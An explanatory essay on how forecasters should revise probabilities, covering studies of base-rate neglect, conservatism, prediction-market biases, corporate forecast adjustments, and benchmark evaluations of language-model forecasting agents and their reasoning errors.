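Something similar applies to questions with a fixed date. In Lewis's example, a forecaster gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Macron will probably win, so the next piece of news will probably favour him and might raise the forecast to 63%. Unfavourable news would be more surprising and might lower it to 54%. If favourable news is twice as likely as unfavourable news, the average forecast remains 60%.

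A forecaster who jumps ahead of this process can look better than they are. Suppose ten events each have a 90% chance and nine happen. A forecaster who said 99% every time would have seen the consensus move towards them on nine of the ten questions. But their Brier score would be worse than if they had stayed at 90% (0.098 against 0.090), because the one failure adds so much to it.

### Frequent small revisions

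The main study of how good forecasters revise is *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020). It covers 515 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project and 481 questions, mostly about world politics. The average volunteer revised only once per question, by 20 percentage points.

The researchers measured each person's habits on a random half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half. They divided people at the median for how often they revised and how far they moved each time. On a Brier scale from 0 to 1, the four groups scored as follows:

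| | Small revisions | Large revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.146 | 0.187 |
| Infrequent | 0.197 | 0.216 |

In the study, people who made small revisions did better mainly because their first forecasts were already good and needed little correction. When the researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, the scores got worse by up to 4%, so the study doesn't support advising forecasters to make smaller changes. Revisions 20 to 30% larger improved the scores, but only by 0.3%.

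People who revised often were no more accurate than others at the start, but they were considerably more accurate by their last forecast. They also followed more news links, so their advantage presumably came from finding new information, which a forecaster can choose to do. Entering the same number again was associated with slightly worse accuracy.

In 73% of the questions that the researchers classified, timing was relevant to the outcome and nothing had changed by the deadline. The ideal forecast on these questions usually declines gradually, in small steps. On the remaining questions, the link between small revisions and accuracy was about a third as strong and could have been due to chance, although only 165 forecasters had answered enough of them to be included. Nobody can sort questions this way in advance, because the sorting depends on the outcome, but the result suggests that small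 revisions are partly a sign that little has changed in the world.

Some evidence suggests that a running estimate helps machines as well. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting agent that rewrites its probability and a summary of the evidence after every search. Removing this record lowered the agent's score by 3.0 points on a 100-point index, while removing web search lowered it by 4.6. Because the test removed the summary along with the probability, the benefit may come from keeping better notes rather than from the running estimate.

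*Lumpy Forecasts* finds that forecasters changed their predictions of annual inflation less often as the release of the figure approached, although that is when the most information is available. For questions with a deadline, it helps to work out at the start how the forecast should change if there is no news, as in the table of falling forecasts above. The forecaster can then follow that path and focus on looking for developments that should change it.

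### When a large jump is right

Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where large shifts are common, as in sports, where one event can change a whole season, or in drug trials, which release a few very informative results. Many catalysts, such as court rulings and committee votes, resemble trial results because they remove most of the uncertainty at once.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 should move a forecast from 30% to 81%. Moving only to 40% that day, and planning to go further later in the week, would worsen the expected Brier score by about 0.17 for as long as the forecast stayed at 40%. Caution is a good reason to choose a smaller ratio, but a forecaster who has chosen one has no reason to apply it in stages.

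An important event doesn't always justify a large change in the forecast, because the forecaster may already have allowed for it. Adelita Grijalva had promised to sign the Epstein petition weeks before she could, so a forecaster who took her promise seriously would have had little reason to raise the probability further when she signed.

Forecasters can check over many questions whether they revise their forecasts too much. If their probabilities are rational, the squared changes in a forecast, added up until the question resolves, should average p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. For a first forecast of 30%, that is 0.21. The total for a single question can be far from this average, since a slow decline to 0% gives a total close to zero and a late jump to 100% gives a large one.

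Atanasov and colleagues applied this test to their volunteers. People who made large revisions exceeded the expected total by 0.074 on average, while those who made small ones exceeded it by only 0.006. Yet slightly larger revisions would have improved the final forecasts. These findings can both be true if people respond too weakly to relevant news and also respond to irrelevant news, which adds movement in random directions.

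## Overreacting to a vivid event

Laboratory experiments clearly show that people give base rates too little weight. It is less clear from these experiments how much this matters in forecasting, where forecasters must find the right base rate themselves and the news may have changed the process that produced it. Company sales forecasts and prediction markets are closer to those conditions, although their errors also have other causes.

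### Engineers, lawyers and taxis

In 1973 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported an experiment in which people read short descriptions of men and judged how likely each was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. One of the men was Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who had no interest in politics and enjoyed carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. The researchers told one group that the descriptions were drawn at random from those of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told the other group that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers.

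The test doesn't require knowing exactly how strongly a taste for mathematical puzzles suggests an engineer. The prior odds of an engineer are 30/70 in one group and 70/30 in the other, so whatever likelihood ratio people give the description, the odds should be 5.44 times as high in the second group. If the first group says 50%, the second should say 84%. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin's *Base-Rate Neglect* (2019) reports that, averaged over five descriptions, the first group said 50% and the second said 55%. Tversky and Kahneman called this a "sharp violation of Bayes' rule" in *Judgment under Uncertainty*.

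Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, proposed that people predict by representativeness. To judge whether Jack is an engineer, people consider how closely he resembles their idea of one, which doesn't depend on how many engineers there are.

The order of the information also seems to matter. In a later version that Benjamin and colleagues describe, people who read the base rate first gave an average of 53% whether most of the men were engineers or lawyers. Those who read the description first gave 57% when most were engineers and 39% when most were lawyers. That difference is much larger, though still too small. After reading the news, a forecaster might therefore do well to look at the base rate again before choosing a number.

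The taxicab problem, also from Kahneman and Tversky, replaces the personality sketch with a statistic. In a certain city, 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness says it was Green. In tests under similar conditions, the witness gets each colour right 80% of the time. Out of 100 accidents like this, 15 would involve Green cabs, and the witness would correctly call 12 of them Green. The other 85 would involve Blue cabs, and the witness would wrongly call 17 of those Green. So when the witness says the cab was Green, it was Green in 12 of 29 cases, or 41%.

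When the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel gave people this problem in 1980, the most common answer was 80%, given by 36% of them. Only about 10% came close to 41%. Roughly 5% made the opposite mistake, answering about 15%, as if the witness had said nothing.

Both facts in the taxicab problem are plain percentages, so neither resemblance nor vividness can explain why people neglect the base rate. Bar-Hillel argued that people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the most relevant item dominate. On this account, the witness's report dominates because it is about the specific cab in the accident, while the 85% figure describes cabs in general.

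On this account, people would give a base rate more weight when they can see it as a cause. Kahneman and Tversky tested a version in which the two companies were the same size but one was involved in 85% of the accidents. That suggests its drivers are careless, and people's answers moved from the witness's 80% towards the correct 41%, although the arithmetic was the same. A forecaster may likewise find it easier to take a low passage rate seriously after working out why the bills failed.

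### Was the neglect overstated?

Jonathan Koehler argued in a 1996 review that psychologists had oversold these results. He concluded that people almost always use base rates to some extent, and that how much they use them depends on how the experimenter asks the question. He also doubted that we can learn much about real decisions from the laboratory tasks. An experimenter can state that 30 of 100 men are engineers, but a forecaster has to choose a reference class and decide whether its rate still applies, and it can be sensible to give a doubtful rate less than full weight.

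Later evidence supports Koehler on how much people neglect base rates, but not his suggestion that the neglect is mainly a product of laboratory experiments. Benjamin and colleagues cite reviews which found that stating a problem in counts, as with the 100 accidents above, reduces the neglect but doesn't eliminate it. Extensive training with feedback also reduces it only partly. People still neglected base rates in market experiments that paid them for good answers, and the neglect was widespread in a large representative sample of Germans.

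Professionals can make this mistake too. In a 1997 study, school psychologists given both the base rate and the results of a screening test judged learning disabilities less accurately, and with more confidence, than those given only the base rate. The cases were hypothetical, but the result suggests that adding specific information can make judgments worse.

### Prior odds raised to a power

Benjamin and colleagues describe the error with a small change to Bayes' rule:

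new odds = (old odds)^α × likelihood ratio

If the power α is 1, this is the ordinary rule. If α is 0, the forecaster ignores the base rate, and values in between give it partial weight.

Suppose a bill has a 10% chance of passing, or odds of 1 to 9, and a forecaster then gets news with a likelihood ratio of 3. The correct odds are now 3 to 9, or 25%. If α is one half, the forecaster behaves as if the starting odds were the square root of 1/9, or 1 to 3. Multiplying by 3 gives even odds, or 50%.

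| Power (α) | Forecast after the news |
|---|---|
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 25% |
| 0.88 | 30% |
| 0.61 | 44% |
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.43 | 54% |
| 0 (base rate ignored) | 75% |

Three of these powers are estimates from experiments in which people judged, for example, which of two urns a sample of coloured balls had come from. The average across 14 papers was 0.61. In the six papers that paid people for accuracy it was 0.43, so paying them didn't solve the problem. In a separate group of experiments, where people revised their estimates after each of several samples, it was 0.88. The answers about engineers and lawyers imply a power of about 0.12, and someone who answers 80% to the taxicab problem has a power of 0.

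In this model, the forecaster discounts the base rate whenever news arrives, so even uninformative news pulls the forecast towards 50%. In a 1992 experiment by Dale Griffin and Tversky, people started with a 90% chance that a coin was biased to land heads 60% of the time rather than 40%, and then learned that ten spins had produced five heads. That result is equally likely with either kind of coin, so they should have stayed at 90%, but the median answer was 60%. After six heads, which is mild evidence for the heads-biased coin, the right answer was 95% and the median was 70%.

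News that weakly supports the outcome the base rate already favours can therefore move a forecast in the opposite direction. If the bill with a 10% chance gets mildly bad news, with a likelihood ratio of one half, the forecast should fall to 5%. When the prior odds are raised to the power of one half, it rises to 14%.

These small errors can build up if the forecaster treats each revised estimate as the new prior and discounts it again. Starting at 10%, a forecaster who raises the prior odds to the power of one half would move to 25%, then 37%, then 43% after three pieces of uninformative news. With the milder power of 0.88, the forecast would still reach 18%. Forecasters can avoid this drift by returning to the original base rate from time to time and weighing all the evidence against it at once.

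The forecast also depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. With a power of one half and uninformative news, a forecaster who considers only "passes" and "fails" moves from 10% to 25%. One who splits failure into two equally likely outcomes, a defeat on the floor and no vote at all, moves only to 19%. Listing the separate ways an event might not happen therefore partly corrects the overreaction.

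People in these experiments underused the new evidence as well. When Griffin and Tversky's subjects started from even odds and saw eight heads in ten spins, their median answer was 80%, although the correct answer was 92%. People can therefore neglect the base rate without overreacting to news. Theories that try to reconcile the two errors bear on which one to expect in a given case.

### A union leader's threat

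The Opus agent's 72% forecast of a new strike by Nigerian lecturers, which never came, looks like a simple overreaction to their union president's threat. A threat like this is weak evidence, because union leaders threaten strikes when they intend to call one and also when they want better terms from a deal that is nearly done. Moving from the stronger system's 30% to 72% on the threat alone would need a likelihood ratio of 6, meaning that such threats are six times as common before strikes as before settlements. (The agent had other evidence too, such as reports that many union branches had voted to continue the action.)

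The agent's searches also appear to have biased the evidence it found, judging by the trace in Liptay and colleagues' paper. All ten queries contained the word "strike" and seven contained "indefinite", but the agent never searched for how the union's earlier warning strikes had ended. Searches for an indefinite strike tend to find articles about the possibility of one, with quotations from the people threatening it.

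The agent cited the union's record, which it said "strongly favors escalation", but the only earlier strike it described was the one in 2022, which lasted about eight months. A dramatic precedent can mislead just as a dramatic quotation can. The agent needed a count of past warning strikes, along with what followed each one and how soon.

The timing mattered because the union usually gives the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike. The agent called the ten weeks to 31 December "a very long period" with many opportunities to escalate. But the union allowed a month for talks after suspending its action, which left only a few weeks before Christmas. Rumours of a strike starting on 21 November circulated, but the union's national office denied them. The December agreement included a 40% pay rise.

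Errors like this were not the usual reason for the agent's bad scores. Experts reviewed 130 of its worst forecasts and found serious errors of strategic reasoning in only 24.

### Adding news to a model's forecast

A more direct test for overreaction is to ask for the same forecast with and without news. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) did this with four language models and 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, all from the first seven months of 2025. The models answered first from the question and its date alone, then again with up to ten news extracts from before the question opened.

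One question was whether US tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model answered no with 85% confidence, citing precedent and the difficulty of enacting such a policy. After reading headlines from late April and May suggesting that tariffs were likely to reach 150%, it answered yes with 65% confidence. Going from a 15% chance to a 65% chance implies a likelihood ratio of about 10, which is far too high for reports about what a government might do. The tariffs did not exceed 150% by the deadline.

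On another question, a model raised its probability that the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June from 34% to 54% after reading about record highs and analysts' optimistic targets. The index was not above 6,050 that day. The error was smaller than the tariff one, but the forecast still went from right to wrong because it crossed 50%.

Karkar and Chopra chose these examples to illustrate failures, so the totals are more informative:

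| Model | Correct without news (of 150) | Correct with news (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 88 |

With news, three models did slightly worse and one did slightly better, all by amounts that could easily be chance. News seemed to help on finance and sports and hurt on entertainment and technology, but there were only 25 questions on each subject, so a single answer changes a model's accuracy by four percentage points.

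The Brier scores in the study are hard to trust. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but scored 0.40, even though the worst possible score for probabilities that agreed with its answers is 0.34. This is probably because the models sometimes gave their confidence in the answer "no" and the scoring treated it as the probability of "yes".

The four models tested could not search further to check a headline, and newer, much stronger models have since replaced them. The test shows that news can turn a good forecast into a bad one, but not that it usually does, or that current models are as easily swayed.

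### When people override a formula

In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed nearly 100 studies comparing human experts with statistical formulas. The formula did at least as well in virtually all of them. They also considered what happens when experts see the formula's answer and can override it.

In one study, a formula for detecting progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests was right in 83% of new cases. Clinicians with the same test results were right in about 60%. When they also saw the formula's conclusion, inexperienced clinicians reached 68% and experienced ones 75%, so both groups would have done better by copying it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl, who discuss this study among others, concluded that clinicians find too many exceptions to the formula, the usual objection to Meehl's own broken-leg case.

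Those clinicians had no information that the formula lacked. A forecaster who knows of a catalyst does have extra information, and so do production planners in companies, who may know about a promotion or a lost customer that doesn't appear in past sales. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined how planners at four companies used such knowledge to adjust computer forecasts. Upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy and were more often in the wrong direction.

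An earlier version of the study, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues' *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives detailed figures. For the three manufacturers (of drugs, food and household products), the errors as a percentage of actual sales were:

| Adjustment | Mean error, computer | Mean error, adjusted | Median error, computer | Median error, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
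| Downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |

Downward adjustments reduced both the median and the mean error. Upward adjustments slightly reduced the median error but greatly increased the mean, which suggests that many were useful and a minority were very bad. About 34% of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, and another 32% went in the right direction but too far.

Some of the contrast comes from how the study measures error. A forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100% of actual sales, while one that is too high can be wrong by several hundred per cent, so excessive optimism can raise the measured error more than excessive pessimism can.

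Larger adjustments were also more often in the right direction. Among upward adjustments, 74% of the larger ones were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones, which is little better than chance. For downward adjustments, the figures were 79% and 63%. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) suggest that planners need nerve to make a large change and so usually have a good reason for it, while they make many small changes to show they are doing something. Large adjustments were still prone to overshoot, because planners who were right that sales would rise often expected too big a rise.

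The case against small adjustments is consistent with the finding that good forecasters make frequent small revisions. Many of those revisions reflected the time left before a deadline, whereas the planners often had no new information. The planners were also good at finding explanations for random movements in a sales graph. Fildes and Goodwin compare this with a day in December 2003 when Bloomberg News attributed a rise in US Treasury prices to the capture of Saddam Hussein and, half an hour later, attributed a fall to the same event.

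Overall, the manufacturers' adjustments reduced the mean error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin write that the improvement would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned upward adjustments, but that seems to be the gain on the downward adjustments alone. Averaged over all the adjusted forecasts, upward and downward, the gain would have been about 9 points, still more than twice the actual reduction.

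The fourth company, a retailer, appears to have done far worse. Its upward adjustments doubled the mean error, from 32% to 65%. But the planners were often estimating how much stock would be enough to avoid running out, not the most likely level of sales. Their record is therefore poor evidence about judgment, though it does show that errors can grow when people haven't agreed on what a forecast means.

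Fildes and Goodwin attribute the difference between upward and downward adjustments mainly to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. A forecaster with no stake in a bill or a strike may not share that bias. But forecasters often use catalysts much as the planners used upward adjustments, raising a forecast because an upcoming event ought to make something happen. The companies' results suggest that both the direction and the size of such a change are worth checking.

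### The price of unlikely outcomes

If people overrate vivid but improbable events, contracts on such events should be overpriced in prediction markets, and on Kalshi they are. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined more than 300,000 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025. They found that buyers of contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average, while buyers of contracts costing more than 50 cents made a small profit. Economists call this pattern the favourite–longshot bias because it was first noticed in horse betting.

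The bias looks much larger in money than in probability. Ignoring fees, if 5-cent contracts lose 60% on average, they pay off about 2% of the time instead of 5%. Someone who used the price as a forecast would be off by three percentage points, which adds only about 0.001 to the expected Brier score. The error matters more to a forecaster comparing rare risks, because it makes a 2% risk look two and a half times as large as it is.

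The evidence from Polymarket is less consistent. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades and found that the return on purchases below 10 cents depended on how they averaged them:

| What gets equal weight | Average return below 10 cents |
|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% |
| Each contract | −6.3% |
| Each event | +4.1% |

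A single event can have many contracts, such as one for each of twenty candidates in an election. Cheap contracts did worst in events with many contracts and in events that attracted the most money. The figure for each dollar spent is also uncertain enough to be consistent with no loss. Cheap contracts lost money in politics and cryptocurrency by both of the first two measures, but they made money in sports.

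The simplest of several rival explanations for the losses is that traders overestimate small probabilities. Bürgi and colleagues built a model of Kalshi in which the average trader's belief lies 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%, so that a 5% chance looks like about 9%. With this modest bias and ordinary disagreement among traders, the model reproduced the losses well. Without the bias, it predicted that traders who post offers for others to accept would profit most on cheap contracts. In reality they lost money on those contracts, though less than the traders who accepted their offers.

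Another explanation is that betting against an unlikely event ties up a lot of money for a small gain. A trader who thinks a 5-cent contract is worth 2 cents must put up about 95 cents to bet against it and may not get paid for months. This probably contributes to high prices for distant events, but Bürgi and colleagues found the bias even on the last day of trading. On Polymarket, the losses were no smaller in events where the rules let traders bet against several outcomes with less cash.

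Some people may buy longshots because they enjoy a small chance of a large win, as they do with lottery tickets. But if a fixed group of gamblers caused the losses on longshots, that group's returns should be especially poor. The 10% of Polymarket accounts with the strongest habit of buying longshots made about 27% of the purchases of cheap contracts in the following month, but they earned roughly the same return as other buyers of those contracts. Losses also appeared among experienced traders and in markets without reported fees. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe conclude that their evidence narrows the possible explanations but does not identify a single cause.

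Bürgi and colleagues found the bias in contracts on inflation, share indexes and the weather, few of which involve anything dramatic. The markets are therefore good evidence that contracts on unlikely outcomes are often overpriced, but weak evidence that exciting news is the reason.

How much to correct a market price depends on the subject and the time left. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) used 353 million trades on the two exchanges and found that political prices were too close to 50%. On Kalshi, contracts trading at 75 cents paid off about 89% of the time in politics but only 69% of the time in weather, where prices were too extreme shortly before the outcome. In all six subjects, prices leaned further towards 50% when more than a month remained than in the last hour. By Le's estimate for political contracts a week before they close, a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability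 of about 2%, assuming no general tilt towards yes or no.

The size of this correction is uncertain. Le counted every trade, so heavily traded elections had a large influence on the result. Bürgi and colleagues instead used at most one price per contract per day and found a weaker bias in politics than in most other subjects.

### Forecasters who called the big one

Overreaction can persist because it sometimes produces spectacular successes. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to signals make more extreme predictions, so they are more likely to be right when something extreme happens. Correctly predicting an extreme event may therefore be a sign of poor judgment, as Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*.

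Suppose that 50 of 1,000 small companies will become big hits, and that excited press coverage appears for 30 of those 50 and for 190 of the other 950. The coverage has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the chance of a hit from 5% to about 14%. One forecaster predicts a hit whenever the coverage appears, while another takes account of the base rate and never puts the chance of a hit above 50%.

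The first forecaster correctly picks 30 hits and the second picks none. But the first also wrongly picks 190 companies that failed to take off and misses 20 hits, for 210 mistakes in total. The second makes only 50. An employer or television producer looking for someone who saw the last big hit coming would choose the first.

Denrell and Fang found results consistent with their argument in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. Their claim is about what a successful extreme prediction suggests on average, and some people who make one do have unusual insight. Identifying those people requires looking at all their forecasts, including the extreme events they predicted that never happened.

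## Holding to the rate too long

Forecasters also make the opposite mistake, staying close to their starting estimate when the evidence justifies a much larger move. Psychologists first studied this with bags of coloured chips. In a task that Ward Edwards reported in 1968, summarized on a site run by the Swiss university EPFL, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one before drawing the next, and gets eight red and four blue. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red bag at around 70%.

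The correct answer is about 97%. A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag, and a blue chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the other bag, so the four blue chips cancel four of the reds. The remaining four reds multiply the odds by (7/3)^4, or about 30. An answer of 70% would be right after a single red chip, so most people treated four chips' worth of evidence as if it were one chip's worth.

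Edwards called this conservatism. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), he described changes of opinion as orderly and usually proportional to what Bayes' rule requires, but too small. Phillips and Edwards had found in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (1966) that the shortfall didn't depend on the starting probabilities or the amount of data, but was larger when each piece of evidence was more informative. This suggests that forecasters may underreact most to the most informative catalysts.

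People might underrate each chip, or they might judge single chips well but combine them badly. In the Michigan experiments with invented intelligence reports, people's conclusions fell far short of what their own likelihood ratios implied, which suggests that they combined the evidence badly. If so, multiplying the ratios on paper should help.

These experiments don't test whether people notice that an old rate has stopped applying, because a bag's contents never change. But they suggest how far short people's revisions could fall. If the evidence justifies a move from 30% to 81%, someone who used only a quarter of its strength, as people did in the chip task, would stop at 43%.

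### Where the agents went wrong

The most detailed evidence from real forecasting questions comes from Liptay and colleagues, whose study is also the source of the Brazilian bill example. They used 1,417 yes/no questions posed in October 2025 and resolved by the end of December. They saved an average of about 10,100 web pages per question, and the forecasting agents could search only this frozen archive. The agents' instructions were to research the question and give a probability, with no advice on how to forecast.

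On the 1,367 questions that all of these forecasters answered, the Brier scores were:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Stronger system | 0.119 |
| Average of four agents | 0.125 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 agent | 0.130 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro agent | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 agent | 0.152 |

The stronger system averaged several runs, used forecasts on related questions, and corrected for past miscalibration and for biases in the written reasoning. It beat the Opus agent by 0.011, with a margin of error from 0.006 to 0.017. For comparison, missing the correct probability by 10 percentage points on every question would worsen a forecaster's score by 0.010, as would missing it by 50 points on one question in 25.

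A few bad mistakes can therefore account for much of such a gap. A lead of 0.011 per question adds up to about 15 points of squared error over 1,367 questions. The Brazilian and Nigerian questions contributed about 0.4 each. If all 24 serious errors that the expert reviewers found had added as much, they would make up about two-thirds of the total, but the researchers chose these two as case studies, and they may have been unusually large.

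The reviewers' 24 cases fell into these types:

- judging an outcome by its most extreme version
- extrapolating a base rate after something had disrupted the process behind it
- producing a good analysis and then retreating to a more conservative number
- misjudging whether leaders would do what they had said
- misreading the main incentives that leaders faced

The forecasts on EU sanctions, the peso and New York turnout are examples of extrapolating a base rate too far. The researchers don't say how many of the 24 forecasts belong to each type, so we can't tell from the study how common base-rate anchoring was. A blog post from their company, FutureSearch, says this error turned up more often than its reverse, but that is one employee's impression. The 24 also include the Nigerian strike forecast, in which the agent expected too much change.

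Moving a forecast back toward the historical rate just to be safe can make it worse. In the earlier stalled-bill example, a forecaster who was 70% sure that the leadership wanted the bill passed arrived at 69%. Moving halfway back to the old rate of 30% would give about 49%, the same forecast as if she were only 35% sure about the leadership. The 69% already included the possibility that nothing had changed, so moving to 49% counts that doubt twice. If 69% was right, the move worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.04.

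A forecaster whose past analyses have tended to overshoot, as the odds multipliers did in Cao and colleagues' test, has good reason to shrink the next adjustment. But that correction should be based on a record of past forecasts and apply to all analyses of the same kind.

### Pricing only the most extreme version

A question about whether something will happen usually covers a range of events, from mild to drastic. FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* describes three questions on which the Opus agent correctly explained why the drastic version was unlikely, but then assigned that low probability to the whole range.

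| Event by 31 December 2025 | Forecast | Version the agent focused on | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drone strike or airstrike in Venezuela | 15% | A major attack | A CIA drone hit an empty dock |
| Nuclear inspection in Iran, outside the Bushehr power plant | 7% | Access to the bombed enrichment sites | Inspectors visited undamaged sites |
| Announced start of direct Israel–Lebanon negotiations | 3% | Formal peace talks | Envoys met with a US official in the chair |

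On Venezuela, the agent listed Russian-supplied air defences, opposition in Congress and the region, and analysts' view that there were too few troops for a full-scale invasion. The actual event was a single drone strike on a dock that killed nobody, and none of these obstacles would do much to stop it. The agent did consider a covert CIA operation, but assumed it wouldn't include an air strike.

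A forecaster who uses the rate of invasions to estimate the chance of any strike will set the probability too low. This resembles base-rate anchoring, but the mistake is using a rate that measures a different outcome. The remedy is to divide the outcome into versions that don't overlap and add up their probabilities. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the most serious strike in the period is a major attack, a 5% chance that it is a limited bombing campaign, and a 15% chance that it is one small or covert strike. The forecast for any strike should then be 22%, with 15 points coming from small or covert strikes, which someone thinking about war would overlook.

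Adding up the probabilities of different versions of an event can also make a forecast too high. Ten far-fetched versions at 2% each add up to 20%, and a forecaster may give each one 2% only because zero feels too confident. A safer method is to start with the mildest event that would count and ask what would have to happen to prevent it.

These three examples vary in how clearly they show a reasoning error. FutureSearch accepts that the Venezuelan strike was surprising. In Iran, inspectors had been making quiet visits since late August, and the International Atomic Energy Agency later documented seven inspections at four sites other than Bushehr. But Iran's foreign ministry confirmed the visits only on 10 November, after the agent's forecast, so the agent may have been unable to know about them. It could still have noticed that roughly thirteen of Iran's monitored sites had escaped the bombing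 in June, and that letting inspectors into those would be a much smaller concession for Iran.

The Israel–Lebanon forecast is harder to defend. The agent cited an article about a US envoy pushing Lebanon towards direct talks, but dismissed that route because one attempt had collapsed on 20 October. The meeting came about in roughly that way. Some of the risk came from the question's wording, since people could disagree over whether a meeting chaired by an American counts as direct negotiation. The 3% forecast made almost no allowance for the possibility that it would count.

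### One period and one company

The evidence covers only a single quarter. The questions lean towards politics, diplomacy and economics, which may be why so many of the errors concern leaders' incentives. FutureSearch, which built the archive, the agents and the stronger system, also offers a forecasting service. The researchers acknowledge that the stronger system may be overfitted, that is, better suited to these questions than to new ones.

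A more important limitation is that the reviewers examined only bad forecasts. This leaves out the catalysts that the agent rightly ignored, as the Brazilian case showed, and any good forecasts that it reached by bad reasoning. Some of the bad forecasts may have been bad luck, since even a perfect forecaster will sometimes give 10% to things that happen. The reviewers tried to allow for this, and comparing the agent with a system that had no access to the outcomes helped.

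However, the errors don't seem to be random slips. When the researchers ran the Opus agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50% for 89 questions (45%), all were on the right side for 36, and they were split for 75. Running the agent again would have helped little with those 89. The researchers can't tell how many of these misses came from a repeated mistake, how many came from a lack of crucial information, and how many were sound forecasts of events that went the other way.

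### Has anyone measured this in newer models?

The study's successor, BTF-3, has 2,386 questions, of which 2,015 are yes/no. FutureSearch (2026) tested newer models on it between June and August 2026. On the yes/no questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.116, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.130 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on a low-effort setting, scored 0.137. FutureSearch's own system, which combines several agents' forecasts, scored 0.112. Its lead over the best single agent was smaller than in the earlier study, though Opus 5 is now one of the agents it combines. The two studies used different questions, so comparing their scores doesn't measure how much the models improved.

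FutureSearch has published no count of error types for BTF-3. However, it did check the questions where Opus 5 beat the other models by most, to make sure that Opus 5 hadn't already known the answers. On most of them, Opus 5 was rightly sceptical that an event would happen by a deadline, while the other models expected too much change, the opposite of base-rate anchoring. Opus 5 may have been too sceptical on some of the questions it got badly wrong, which the check didn't cover.

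Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested eight recent models on 287 questions dated 1 July 2026, with and without access to news and web pages. They counted a question as a failure if the models' average Brier score was worse than 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%. Searching turned 41 failures into successes and 11 successes into failures. In the corrected cases they traced, the models had extended a past trend when they couldn't search, and with search they relied instead on evidence such as a central bank's split vote and guidance.

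That is close to base-rate anchoring, but the models extrapolated because they had no news, not because they had read it and discounted it. The researchers found other problems in agents that failed despite searching. These agents trusted specific but unofficial reports over newer official statements, followed a mistaken public consensus, and applied facts about one case to another, such as using one coin's production timeline for a different coin.

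So neither benchmark has measured base-rate anchoring in newer models. To measure it, researchers would need to select questions with a plausible catalyst before knowing the results, then compare the average forecast with how often the outcome occurred. If agents gave these outcomes a 30% chance on average and half of them happened, that would be anchoring, regardless of how the agents explained their forecasts.

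### Forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine

On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, people could predict from 11 December 2021 whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Russia began its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives the community's forecast on five earlier dates (the odds and Brier scores are calculated from it):

| Date | Forecast | Odds | Brier score |
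|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December | 35% | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 18 January | 52% | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| 12 February | 65% | 1.86 | 0.12 |
| 19 February | 75% | 3.00 | 0.06 |
| 22 February | 89% | 8.09 | 0.01 |

Over ten weeks the odds rose by a factor of 15. The forecast passed even odds in mid-January and then fell back below them. Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* puts it at 44% around 31 January and 49% on 2 February, although Metaculus describes the forecast as steadily increasing. Russia and the United States were holding talks on European security in January. The odds rose fastest at the end, from 3:1 to about 8:1 in the three days to 22 February. On 21 February, Vladimir Putin announced that he was sending "peacekeepers" into the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine.

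Other crowds had similar or lower forecasts. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021), which required at least 50,000 Russian troops to enter, also finished at 89%. Manifold, a prediction market, was at 36% ten days before the invasion and barely reached 50% before it began. According to Astral Codex Ten, these forecasts are hard to compare because the sites worded their questions differently.

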